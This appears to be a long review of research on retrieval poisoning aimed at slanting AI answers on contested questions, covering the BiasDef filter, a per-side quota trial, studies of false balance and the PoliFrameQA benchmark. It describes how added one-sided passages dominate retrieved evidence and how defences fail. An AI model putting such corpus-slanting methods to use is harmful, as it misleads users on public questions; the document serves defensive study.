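Wu and Saxena designed a filter, BiasDef, based on the fact that added passages must be both unusually relevant and unusually one-sided to succeed. If the most relevant candidates also lean differently from the rest, the filter treats them as suspect.

BiasDef begins with two numbers for each candidate, its relevance and its polarization score. It tries every possible relevance threshold, and each time compares the spread of polarization scores below the threshold with the spread above it. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

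KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the share of the passages below the threshold with score y, and q(y) is the share of those above it. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The filter picks the threshold with the highest divergence, discards everything above it, and passes on the five most relevant of the remaining passages.

Suppose there are 20 candidates, and for simplicity each is either strongly in favour or close to neutral. Of the ten most relevant, eight are strongly in favour. Of the other ten, only two are. A threshold between the two groups gives

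KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 0.83

Now lower the threshold so that 15 candidates lie above it, nine of them strongly in favour, and five lie below it, one of them strongly in favour:

KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.33

The filter would select the first threshold. It would discard all ten passages above it, including the two that were close to neutral, and keep the two strongly supportive passages below it.

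Wu and Saxena prove that the best threshold perfectly separates added passages from ordinary ones if every added passage is more relevant than every ordinary one and the two groups' scores come from different distributions. Real data has two sources of error. Some added passages are no more relevant than ordinary ones, so no threshold can separate them. And with few candidates, the filter can only roughly estimate each distribution. The bound on this second error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of candidates, so halving the bound takes nearly six times as many candidates.

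The next table compares plain similarity ranking, MMR and BiasDef. "Added" is the share of the top five passages that were added, and "recall" is the score for relevant ordinary passages.

| Passages added | Plain: added | MMR: added | BiasDef: added | Plain: recall | MMR: recall | BiasDef: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.58–0.60 |
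| 5 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.19 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.27–0.29 | 0.20 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

When five one-sided passages were added, BiasDef and MMR let through similar numbers of them, but BiasDef retrieved far more of the relevant ordinary passages. When only one was added, BiasDef usually blocked it, unlike MMR. Averaged over the tests, answers with BiasDef were less than a sixth as far from neutral as answers without a defence, and less than a quarter as far as answers with MMR. The filter took about half a second per question.

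BiasDef failed badly on some questions, which the averages don't show. It removed every added passage for more than 70 percent of questions. If that holds across all the settings in the table, added passages must have filled about half of the places, on average, for the remaining questions. A user would then usually get a set with no added passages and sometimes a heavily slanted one. This is a different risk from that of MMR, which typically lets through a single added passage.

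BiasDef also discards ordinary passages when there is no attack, lowering recall from 0.64 to 0.56. This happens because some threshold always has the highest divergence, even if the differences are due to chance, and the filter discards every passage above it. Without an attack, those passages are all ordinary, and often the most relevant.

### Attacks and minority views

For a question about whether a government should build a dam, most of the documents might come from engineers and the power company and discuss costs, flood control and electricity. A few might come from villagers who would lose their homes. The villagers' statements would address the question directly, oppose the dam strongly and resemble one another, so they would look much like an attack by the two numbers that BiasDef uses.

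Whether the filter discarded them would depend on their relevance. BiasDef removes passages above its threshold whatever their stance, so strong dissent below it survives. Another version relies more on stance. It restores discarded passages whose polarization scores are close to those of the passages it kept, and removes others whose embeddings resemble those of the suspect group. In the dam example, it would be more likely to restore a moderate engineer's report than a villager's objection.

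Wu and Saxena argue that attackers face a dilemma because a stronger slant makes their passages more effective but also easier to detect. The same reasoning applies to honest dissent, since the filter can separate a minority's passages more confidently the more they differ from the rest. The recall score doesn't show how often the filter discards honest dissent, because it counts every lost passage the same way, whichever side it supports. One could test this directly by running the filter on an unaltered collection and comparing the stances of the passages it discards with those of the passages it keeps.

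Even a perfect measure of stance wouldn't identify an attack. An advocacy group could publish ten accurate pages about the dam as part of an open campaign, and a company could deceive people by publishing the same pages under invented names. Evidence about the source would help more, such as ten websites that all appeared in the same week. A developer could also use BiasDef to flag passages for review instead of discarding them, though review would be too slow for a live answer. Limiting the number of passages from each side avoids the need to decide who is attacking. In the dam example, one or two of the villagers' statements would stay in the top five, but one or two would also stay if an attacker had written them.

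## Trials of a fixed quota for each side

Yang and colleagues tested a limit on the number of passages from each side, using written answers to 210 contested questions. When added passages had pushed the answers toward one side, the limit brought their average more than halfway back to neutral, and adding an instruction to the prompt removed nearly all the remaining slant. When no passages were added, the average was close to neutral even without the limit, which left little slant to correct.

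### The selection rule

The retriever ranks 50 passages for each question, and a classifier labels the first 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then takes the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If any group falls short, the system searches ranks 21 to 50 for more of that kind. If it still has fewer than five passages, it fills the rest with the highest-ranked remaining passages, whatever their stance.

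This example uses an invented ranking of passages on whether Harbor City should raise its minimum wage. The table lists the passages that matter here, and the rest of the top 50 all support the increase.

| Rank | Stance | Top five by relevance | Quota | Quota if rank 31 were also "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | For | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | For | Yes | – | Yes |
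| 4 | Neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | For | Yes | – | – |
| 7 | Against | – | Yes | Yes |
| 31 | Against | – | Yes | – |
| Bias score | | +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |

Only one opposing passage is in the top 20, so the system has to take the second from rank 31. That passage is probably less relevant than the rank 3 passage it replaces. If the deeper search had found nothing, the system would have restored the rank 3 passage, and the evidence would have leaned toward the rise.

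Yang and colleagues chose these numbers in advance and didn't tune them on the test questions. The rule sets how many passages each side gets but not their order, so one side can still come first more often.

### A trial in both directions

The questions came from 42 topics on a public list of controversial issues, with five questions per topic. The corpus already held human-written arguments from ProCon on both sides of each topic. Yang and colleagues added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, all supporting the proposal in one series and all opposing it in the other. At seven per topic, the additions made up 18.9 percent of the ProCon material on the average topic, but only about 0.6 percent of the whole corpus.

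Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled each one as for, neutral or against. Its labels matched the reference labels for 45 of 50 answers. That check is fairly weak because another model had drafted the reference labels before a person reviewed them, and all 50 answers came from the corpus without additions.

The basic prompt told the generator to use only the documents and not to refuse or state that they were insufficient. In some tests, a "debiasing" instruction after the question warned that the documents might be unbalanced and told the generator to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and reflect any real disagreement in its answer.

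The table gives the average stance of the answers at the highest dose, with 95 percent confidence intervals where Yang and colleagues report them. A positive score means the answers supported the proposals more often than they opposed them.

| Passages and prompt | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 (0.260 to 0.483) | −0.325 (−0.429 to −0.215) |
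| Top five, debiasing prompt | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 (0.219 to 0.438) | −0.234 (−0.332 to −0.143) |
| MMR | +0.197 (0.110 to 0.285) | −0.148 (−0.263 to −0.038) |
| Quota | +0.153 (0.057 to 0.249) | +0.038 (−0.062 to 0.144) |
| Quota, debiasing prompt | +0.024 (−0.067 to 0.113) | +0.019 (−0.049 to 0.095) |

Smaller doses had smaller effects, but even two documents per topic moved the answers to +0.115 in one direction and −0.129 in the other. The improvement from the quota and prompt together was statistically clear at the three higher doses but not at this one.

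### What the prompt could and could not do

Changing the evidence reduced the slant much more than changing the prompt, which on its own removed about a third of the slant toward support and a tenth of the slant toward opposition. If four of the five passages argue for one side, even an even-handed generator has little material from the other, especially when the prompt restricts it to those passages.

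The same instruction was more useful once the quota had supplied both sides. With supporting documents added, it lowered the score from +0.153 to +0.024, a slightly larger drop than it produced alone. The instruction therefore seems to work best as a correction when the evidence is already roughly balanced.

The quota alone didn't make the answers exactly neutral. Its eight scores, one for each direction at each of the four doses, were all positive, from +0.010 to +0.153. Most are too close to 0 to mean much individually, but together they suggest that Opus 4.8 slightly favored a proposal when it had equal numbers of passages for and against. Yang and colleagues suggest that a remaining lean like this might come from bias in the generator, the way the judge assigned labels, or differences in style between the two sets of added documents, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

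This trial measures balance by scoring support for whatever each question proposes, and the proposals don't all come from the same political side. A generator that took the liberal position on every question would support some proposals and oppose others, so its average score could easily be 0. The trial therefore shows that a quota can undo a push toward "yes" or "no", but not that the answers were balanced between left and right.

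### Fewer added passages, more slant

MMR, which penalises passages that resemble those already chosen, came closest to matching the quota. With supporting documents added, the difference between the two was 0.043, with an interval from −0.062 to 0.149, so the trial doesn't show which was better. With opposing documents added, the quota was clearly better, by 0.187 (0.071 to 0.311). Random selection did worse than the quota in both cases.

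The number of added documents that reached the generator doesn't explain these results. The next table gives the average number among the five passages.

| Method | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| Random | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| Quota | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| MMR | 1.05 | 0.90 |

MMR let through slightly fewer added documents than the quota did, but when the added documents were opposing ones, the answers still leaned noticeably toward opposition. This is probably because ProCon's own arguments also favor one side or the other, so a system can exclude most of an attacker's passages and still give the generator three or four ordinary ones that agree with the attacker.

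The quota could draw on passages down to rank 50 when a group was missing, while MMR and random selection could use only the top 20. Some of the quota's advantage may come from these extra candidates.

This was also a milder attack than Wu and Saxena's, in which five additions took more than 90 percent of the top five places. In this trial, seven additions per topic took at most about a third of the places, because they competed with genuine arguments on the same questions. The trial did not show how well the quota would work if added passages filled nearly all of the top 50.

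### Other generators

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the highest dose with four more generators, comparing only the plain top five with the quota and prompt combined.

| Generator | Supporting added, top five | Supporting added, quota and prompt | Opposing added, top five | Opposing added, quota and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
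| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

Seven of the eight scores moved clearly closer to 0. The exception was Gemma with opposing documents added. Its answers shifted toward support by 0.121 (0.036 to 0.207), but they had started at only −0.095, so they could not get much closer to 0. The estimated improvement was 0.081, with an interval that includes 0 (−0.021 to 0.179). Refusals and blocked answers probably don't explain this result, since they removed only nine of the 210 answers before the correction and four after it.

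Gemma also responded less to its passages in general. Its two scores without a quota differ by 0.41, compared with about 0.8 for each of the other three generators. Earlier Gemma models were the least sensitive in the one-passage experiments too. Every test of these four generators combined the quota with the prompt, so the results don't show how much the quota alone would have affected any of them.

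The widths of the confidence intervals give a rough idea of how many answers still took a side and cancelled out in the average. If all 210 answers took a side, split equally between the two, the interval would be about ±0.135, assuming the answers were independent. If every answer was neutral, the interval would have zero width. After the full correction, it was ±0.07 to ±0.09 for Opus 4.8 and ±0.03 to ±0.04 for Gemma. This suggests that Opus still took a side on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 10 percent. Both figures are probably too high, since answers on the same topic tend to agree, which widens the interval. Still, the two systems seem to have differed considerably in how often a user got an answer that took a side, even though their averages were almost the same.

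### A corpus with little slant to correct

The results so far concern slant that the researchers added. Yang and colleagues also ran the system on the original corpus. The average stance was +0.043 with the plain top five and +0.033 with the quota and prompt. The interval for the difference ran from −0.077 to 0.092, so there was no sign of a change.

This is to be expected, because ProCon's editors collect arguments on both sides, and the human-written documents used to train the classifier were split almost evenly between them. A newspaper's archive or a company's files might lean heavily one way without anyone attacking them, and a quota would then have more skew to correct. The trial provides good evidence that a quota can reverse an induced skew, but little evidence of how much everyday slant it would remove.

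The answers did improve in argument coverage. In a blind comparison, GPT-5.4 rated both sets of answers on five-point scales, and its coverage rating rose from 3.995 to 4.505. Relevance rose from 4.72 to 4.88, while source support and accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5.4 judged coverage against the relevant arguments in both sets of passages, so an answer could lose points for leaving out an argument that its own five passages didn't contain. That seems fair from a reader's point of view, because the argument is missing whichever component missed it.

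Two people rated 50 pairs of answers and also scored the corrected ones higher for coverage, by 0.35 and 0.43 points. The difference in GPT-5.4's ratings of the same pairs was 0.74 points, so the automatic ratings may exaggerate the gain. It is also uncertain whether the quota caused the gain. The prompt asked for the strongest evidence on each side, which might have raised coverage even with the same passages, and Yang and colleagues didn't test the quota alone in this setting. They also reused older answers for the comparison, without a record of the exact version of the generator.

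Even so, coverage may be the more useful measure here, because an average stance of 0 can't separate thorough answers from vague ones.

### Missing sides and wrong labels

Counting each question once for each direction, the rule could not fill its quota in 10 of 420 cases, and the missing passage was always a neutral one. These cases came from two topics, standardised testing and over-the-counter birth control, where nearly everything in the corpus argued for one side.

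For one question about birth control, the top 20 passages included 11 supporting, nine opposing and no neutral ones. The deeper search found no neutral passages either, so the generator received three supporting passages and two opposing ones. All five labels were correct and none of the passages was an added document, but the answer supported over-the-counter sales, as it had before the correction.

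A missing side is a much bigger problem than a missing neutral passage. If the top 50 contained nothing against a proposal, the system would pick two supporting passages and a neutral one, then fill the last two places by relevance, most likely with more supporting passages. This never happened in the trial, but it could be common elsewhere. In Chen and Choi's tests, the pooled results from Wikipedia lacked at least one listed view for more than a third of the questions.

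Searching separately for each side can help when the passages exist but rank too low. *MULTI3IR* (2026), a benchmark for finding several perspectives on a question in text and images, tested three retrievers and found that the top 20 results concentrated on one perspective. When the researchers used a description of each perspective as its own query and took results from each list in turn, they found the missing documents. The problem was how the retrievers represented the question, so retrieving more results for the same question would be a less direct remedy. A person or model has to list the perspectives first, and the method can't find passages that aren't in the corpus.

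Wrong labels are harder to notice because the system appears to have met its quota. In the earlier example about digital voting, the top 20 held eight supporting, seven opposing and five neutral passages, more than enough of each. But the classifier mistook two supporting passages for opposing ones, so the generator received four supporting passages, one neutral passage and no opposing ones. The evidence had a bias score of 0 according to the labels, but its actual score was +0.8. The attempt to balance the evidence also raised the number of added documents in the top five from three to four.

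Across all the questions, Yang and colleagues compared those where at least one of the five labels was wrong with those where all five were right. The two groups did not clearly differ in five of six comparisons. The exception was the quota without the prompt when opposing documents had been added, where answers averaged −0.143 for questions with a labelling error and +0.094 for those without.

The +0.038 in the main results is the average across these two groups, and it is near neutral partly because their opposite leanings cancelled out. With correct labels, the quota alone left a lean toward support in both tests, +0.094 in this one and +0.137 in the one with supporting documents added, though only the second is clearly different from 0. A better classifier might therefore have produced a slightly worse average in one of the two tests. The groups may also differ in other ways, since a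 topic that is hard for the classifier may also be harder for the generator.

### When equal space misleads

A quota may be the wrong goal even if it works perfectly. Critics have long complained that journalists mislead the public by giving both sides equal space when nearly all the evidence is on one side. They call this false balance, and their usual example is coverage of climate change.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the complaint with real surveys of leading US economists. Each of 393 participants saw one statement about economic policy and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About half also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

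The economists strongly supported two of the statements. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions at lower cost than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. Thirty-eight percent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

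The paired comments made little difference to how people saw the issues that divided economists. On the issues with strong agreement, the comments made the economists seem much less united. Participants who read them were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These participants all saw the exact percentages, and the order of the percentages and comments did not affect perceived agreement.

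Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. People who read the best and the worst review of each film were less able to tell films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics, even when they also saw a full count of the reviews. The effect was modest in the first two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), where participants had to rate each excerpt before judging the film. Such comments may therefore do more harm when people read them closely.

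The same problem occurs with climate change, on which many people already have opinions. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when a statement of the consensus accompanied them. It didn't matter whether the contrarian was an expert. But when participants then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, the harm disappeared, and some beliefs moved closer to the experts' view.

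This finding and Koehler's can both be right, even though exact figures didn't protect people in Koehler's study, because the comparisons differ. Koehler compared people who saw figures and comments with people who saw figures alone. A clear statement of expert agreement may raise people's estimates by more than an opposing comment lowers them. If so, readers would still do best with the statement and no comment.

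A two-two-one quota applied to the claim about carbon taxes would give the 2 percent the same space as the 93 percent. The experiments didn't involve AI, and a generator could in principle correct some of the imbalance by adding that most economists agree. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) is somewhat encouraging, because none of the three language models it tested shifted to false balance when users expressed scepticism about science, and a Llama model asserted the consensus more often. But a sceptical user is a different influence from two retrieved passages on the minority side. A prompt like the one Yang and colleagues used would also prevent the generator from adding the consensus, because it restricts the generator to the documents.

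### Limiting quotas to contested questions

The simplest reply is to use quotas only on contested questions, as Yang and colleagues did, but a working system would have to recognise contested questions as they arrive.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, show how often sources disagree for reasons unrelated to opinion. Trained annotators judged whether the web results for each of 458 questions conflicted, and why.

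| Relation between the sources | Questions | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the views neutrally |
| Some sources out of date | 62 | Prefer the latest information |
| Some sources false | 5 | Ignore them |

Only a quarter of the questions called for a neutral summary of opposing views. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions in ordinary use will differ. But the examples show how a quota could make answers to the other questions worse. Sources disagreed about whether 35, 37 or 38 countries had recognised same-sex marriage because some were older than others, and giving each number equal space would only repeat outdated figures. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city,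 so a list of points for and against would treat a practical question as a debate.

Sorting questions this way is difficult even for people. The annotators had to separate compatible answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. Two annotators labelled each question independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third then reviewed the result.

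The category that calls for neutral treatment is also broad. It includes questions no study could settle, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, as well as empirical ones, such as whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. On an empirical question, sources may disagree even when most of the good evidence supports one answer. A system that applied a quota whenever its sources conflicted would then produce the false balance that the restriction was meant to prevent.

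### Weighting sides by evidence

Another reply is to keep both sides but give them unequal space. *A dangerous balancing act*, an article about science coverage, quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger, who says balance means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". A system could do this by giving four passages to the better-supported side and one to the other.

It is less clear that readers would draw the right conclusion from the numbers. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 participants, mostly university students, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates of the vaccine and three opponents, and others saw five advocates and one opponent. In all three experiments the debate made people less willing to be vaccinated,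 and the five-to-one majority did not reliably reduce this effect.

In the first two experiments, only one person from each side spoke. In the third, everyone spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among the speakers, so five advocates made no more points than three. Four retrieved passages would usually contain more arguments than one, and those added arguments might persuade readers even though extra people did not. The experiments are better evidence against telling readers that "four sources agree and one disagrees".

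Before the debate, some participants read a short explanation of false balance, with no mention of whether the coming debate was an example. In both experiments that included this warning, participants who read it lost less confidence in the vaccine and less of their willingness to have it. The effect was small, but an AI service could add a warning or a statement of expert opinion without changing which passages it retrieves.

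A system that weights its passages needs to measure how much support each side has. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, propose representing opinions in proportion to how common they are in the corpus. They argue that this addresses the concern about fringe views, since a rare view would get little space.

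They tested their system, which labels the opinions in each document before anyone searches, on posts by online sellers and on hotel reviews. The mix of sentiment in its results was 18 to 48 percent closer to the whole corpus's mix than with ordinary retrieval. On the sellers' posts, annotators preferred its answers in 79 percent of 48 comparisons. Matching the corpus's mix is a sensible goal for hotel reviews, where the share of unhappy guests is part of what a traveller wants to know.

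For a political question, the share of documents on each side mainly reflects who has published more. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus may be a biased sample of opinion. Its balance can also change quickly. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of arguments on each side, and someone adds supporting arguments until the additions make up 18.9 percent of the total, as in the quota trial. Proportional selection would then target a bias score of +0.189, preserving the slant that the quota was designed to remove.

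Proportions are also hard to express in five passages. Economists' views on the carbon tax statement were 93 percent for, 5 percent uncertain and 2 percent against, so the opponents' proportional share would be a tenth of a passage. Rounding would give all five places to supporters, and the reader would not learn that any economist disagreed. A sentence with the percentages would convey the balance more accurately than any five passages, though Koehler's results suggest caution in adding opposing comments to it.

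### Who decides what is contested

Both replies depend on someone judging which issues are controversial. In the quota trial, the people who compiled the list of issues had already made that judgement. A developer could also use such a list, but users will ask about issues that are not on it yet.

A system could instead treat a question as contested when its sources disagree, but this would be easy to exploit. A company that wanted the safety of its product to look like an open question could publish enough opposing pages to create disagreement. The quota would then guarantee those pages two of the five places, which they would have to compete for under ordinary ranking.

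Surveys of experts are harder to manipulate, but they cover few questions and cannot settle most political ones. For example, the economists surveyed agreed that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. Whether a country should adopt a carbon tax also depends on who would pay and how much people today owe to later generations, and economists have no special authority on those questions.

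Most policy questions involve both open disagreements and settled facts, so a single label for the whole question will often be wrong. People can reasonably disagree about parental choice and public health when they debate whether schools should require vaccination. The claim that vaccines cause autism is discredited, but it may well appear in a passage against the requirement, and a quota that reserves two places for opponents could bring it in. A developer could apply the quota to the policy question and check the factual claims in each passage separately, which would let in the argument about parental choice but exclude the claim about autism. That check would need a standard for when a factual claim counts as settled.

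## What models keep when every side is supplied

A quota determines which passages go into the prompt, but the generator still has to leave out most of their content, and it may leave out more from one side than from another. Lai and colleagues built a benchmark, PoliFrameQA, to trace which facts models keep. Every model they tested repeated slanted facts from left, centre and right articles. The evidence that models prefer one side's slanted facts is much weaker.

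### How PoliFrameQA labels facts

Lai and colleagues started with 3,066 sets of three articles about the same issue, one each from a left, centre and right outlet. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each set, and the researchers kept the 1,907 questions that could be answered from any one of the three articles alone. A lack of relevant material therefore can't explain why an answer neglects one side. The articles are short excerpts, averaging 87 words.

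GPT-4o-mini also answered each question three times, using one article each time, and a second model split these answers into about 71,400 individual facts. About 47,000 appear in more than one side's answer and count as shared. Each remaining fact counts as slanted (the informational bias described earlier) if including it could sway a reader, judged against what the other two answers contain, and as neutral otherwise. About 5,200 facts are slanted and 19,200 are neutral.

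Human annotators labelled a sample, and a model labelled the whole set. None of the annotators thought "Netanyahu is 70 years old" was slanted, and all of them thought "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" was. Three out of five thought a statement that errors "were described as 'fundamental'" was slanted. The agreement of 0.46 mentioned earlier is somewhat generous. It falls to 0.29 with a formula that accounts for how common the neutral label was.

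The automatic labels agreed with the annotators' majority at 0.45, compared with 0.35 for a single annotator against the others. So the labelling model is at least as consistent as a person, but people aren't very consistent at this task. A fact counts as slanted if the labelling model estimates that at least 30 percent of a panel would call it slanted. Lowering that cut-off to 25 percent would add 1,731 facts, making the slanted group a third larger. Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute levels because the same labels apply to every model.

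### Three measures on one small answer

Suppose three articles cover the Harbor City wage rise, and together they contain these facts:

| Fact | Source | Label | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council raised the minimum wage to $18 | All three | Shared | Yes |
| 40 restaurants closed in the following year | All three | Shared | Yes |
| 31 had closed the year before | All three | Shared | Yes |
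| The council will vote in June on small firms | Centre, right | Shared | – |
| The council has nine members | Centre | Neutral | – |
| Closures rose as fast in neighbouring towns | Left | Slanted | – |
| Three owners said labour costs forced them to close | Right | Slanted | Yes |
| One family closed its diner after 50 years | Right | Slanted | – |

The answer contains four facts, three of them shared and one slanted. Lai and colleagues' three measures are:

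coverage = shared and neutral facts in the answer / all shared and neutral facts = 3 / 5 = 0.6

bias ratio = slanted facts in the answer / all facts in the answer = 1 / 4 = 0.25

selective bias of a side = that side's slanted facts in the answer / all of that side's slanted facts

Selective bias is 1 / 2 = 0.5 for the right and 0 / 1 = 0 for the left. The centre article has no slanted facts, so it gets no score for this question.

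A low bias ratio does not make an answer fair. Adding the fact about neighbouring towns would give readers the comparison they need to judge the owners' complaint, but it would also raise the bias ratio to 2 / 5 = 0.4, because that fact counts as slanted too. Similar selective bias scores for left and right are closer to what most people mean by balance.

### Weak evidence of a preferred side

Lai and colleagues gave five models all three articles for each question. The last three columns show selective bias.

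| Model | Coverage | Bias ratio | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.587 | 0.113 | 0.620 | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |
| TxGemma 9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest coverage and the highest bias ratio, and Llama 2 had the lowest of both. Lai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between information and slant. They leave GPT-4o-mini out of their rankings because it wrote the reference answers, which means the scoring favors its choice of facts. Among the other four models, Qwen2 covered more than DeepSeek and TxGemma and had a slightly lower bias ratio than either. Without GPT-4o-mini, the evidence for the trade-off comes almost entirely from Llama 2.

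Their other main claim is that models selectively amplify slant from certain sides, but the support for it is weak. The four ranked models repeated right-leaning slanted facts 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than centre ones, but every model's 95 percent confidence interval included zero. Llama 2 had the largest difference, with an interval from −1.3 to +7.5 points. All four differences were in the same direction, but this adds less support than it seems to because the models answered the same questions from the same articles. On a subsample of 500 questions, Qwen2 repeated centre facts slightly more often than right-leaning ones.

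The measure is noisy because each article contributes only about 0.9 slanted facts per question, so a side's score on one question is often 0 or 1. When Lai and colleagues generated new answers to 100 questions with different random seeds, the gap between right and centre stayed positive for TxGemma but changed sign for the other two models. Qwen2's gap was −3.7, −1.7 and +5.7 points in three runs. DeepSeek's was +11.0 points in the original run and −10.1 and −6.1 in the new ones.

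The articles also always came in the order left, centre, right, so the design can't separate the effect of an article's politics from the effect of its position. If models neglect the middle of a prompt, they will neglect the centre article whatever it contains. Position may not be the explanation, since *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found no significant effect of article order when 13 models summarised news from all three sides. Rotating the articles in PoliFrameQA would show whether order matters there.

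These models repeated roughly 50 to 60 percent of the slanted facts and about the same share of the other facts. TxGemma repeated slanted facts a little less often than the rest, and Llama 2 somewhat more often. The slant in the articles therefore carried over into the answers, but it is not clear that the models amplified it in general.

### When saying less looks like neutrality

Lai and colleagues tried four remedies on the 500-question subsample. Two changed only the prompt. One explained left, centre and right reporting and asked for balanced coverage, and the other added a short request for neutrality. The other two retrained the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer had less selective bias. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to score answers, then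 trains the original model to produce answers that score well.

| Model and remedy | Coverage | Bias ratio | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, none | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Llama 2, explanation | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.526 | 0.552 |
| Llama 2, neutrality request | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.589 | 0.553 | 0.586 |
| Llama 2, RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.623 |
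| Llama 2, DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.627 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2, none | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2, explanation | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.578 | 0.564 | 0.576 |
| Qwen2, neutrality request | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.620 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2, DPO | 0.206 | 0.024 | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.655 |

DPO lowered Qwen2's bias ratio from 0.100 to 0.024, which appears to be the best result on that measure. But coverage fell from 0.540 to 0.206, so the answers also lost more than half of the ordinary information.

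The Harbor City example shows how an answer can look neutral by leaving facts out. An answer that said only "The council raised the minimum wage to $18" would have a bias ratio of 0 and no selective bias from any side, but its coverage would be 0.2 and it would omit the closures. Slanted facts are often details about motives or consequences, which a brief answer can easily drop. A developer who tracked only the bias ratio would count such omissions as progress.

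Brevity doesn't fully explain the DPO scores, though. Cutting slanted and ordinary facts in the same proportion leaves the bias ratio unchanged. After DPO, Qwen2 repeated a larger share of each side's slanted facts than before, even though the training rewarded the opposite. With at least as many slanted facts, the ratio could fall to a quarter of its earlier value only if the answers contained about four times as many facts in total. Lai and colleagues say the answers contained far fewer. They don't report the length of these answers, so the contradiction remains, and the low ratio is poor evidence that DPO removed slant.

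Of the remedies, only the explanatory prompt with Qwen2 lowered selective bias for all three sides. It did so by 2 to 5 points, and each of those scores has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The debiasing prompt in the quota trial did better, but that trial measured the answer's overall stance, and an answer can be neutral overall while still repeating slanted facts from both sides.

Huang and colleagues found a similar drawback in news summaries. They tried four prompts meant to reduce bias, and in all three model families the summaries then mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the source articles. No prompt did much to preserve how favourably or unfavourably the sources had described them.

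### Newer and larger models

Lai and colleagues also tested six newer models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on the same 500 questions. The table includes the two older models for comparison.

| Model | Words per answer | Coverage | Bias ratio | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 125 | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 0.359 | 0.118 | 0.411 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
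| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 0.379 | 0.120 | 0.463 | 0.505 | 0.539 |
| Qwen2 7B | 94 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 0.387 | 0.115 | 0.463 | 0.530 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97 | 0.373 | 0.090 | 0.543 | 0.656 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85 | 0.378 | 0.100 | 0.551 | 0.640 | 0.582 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.508 | 0.651 | 0.635 |

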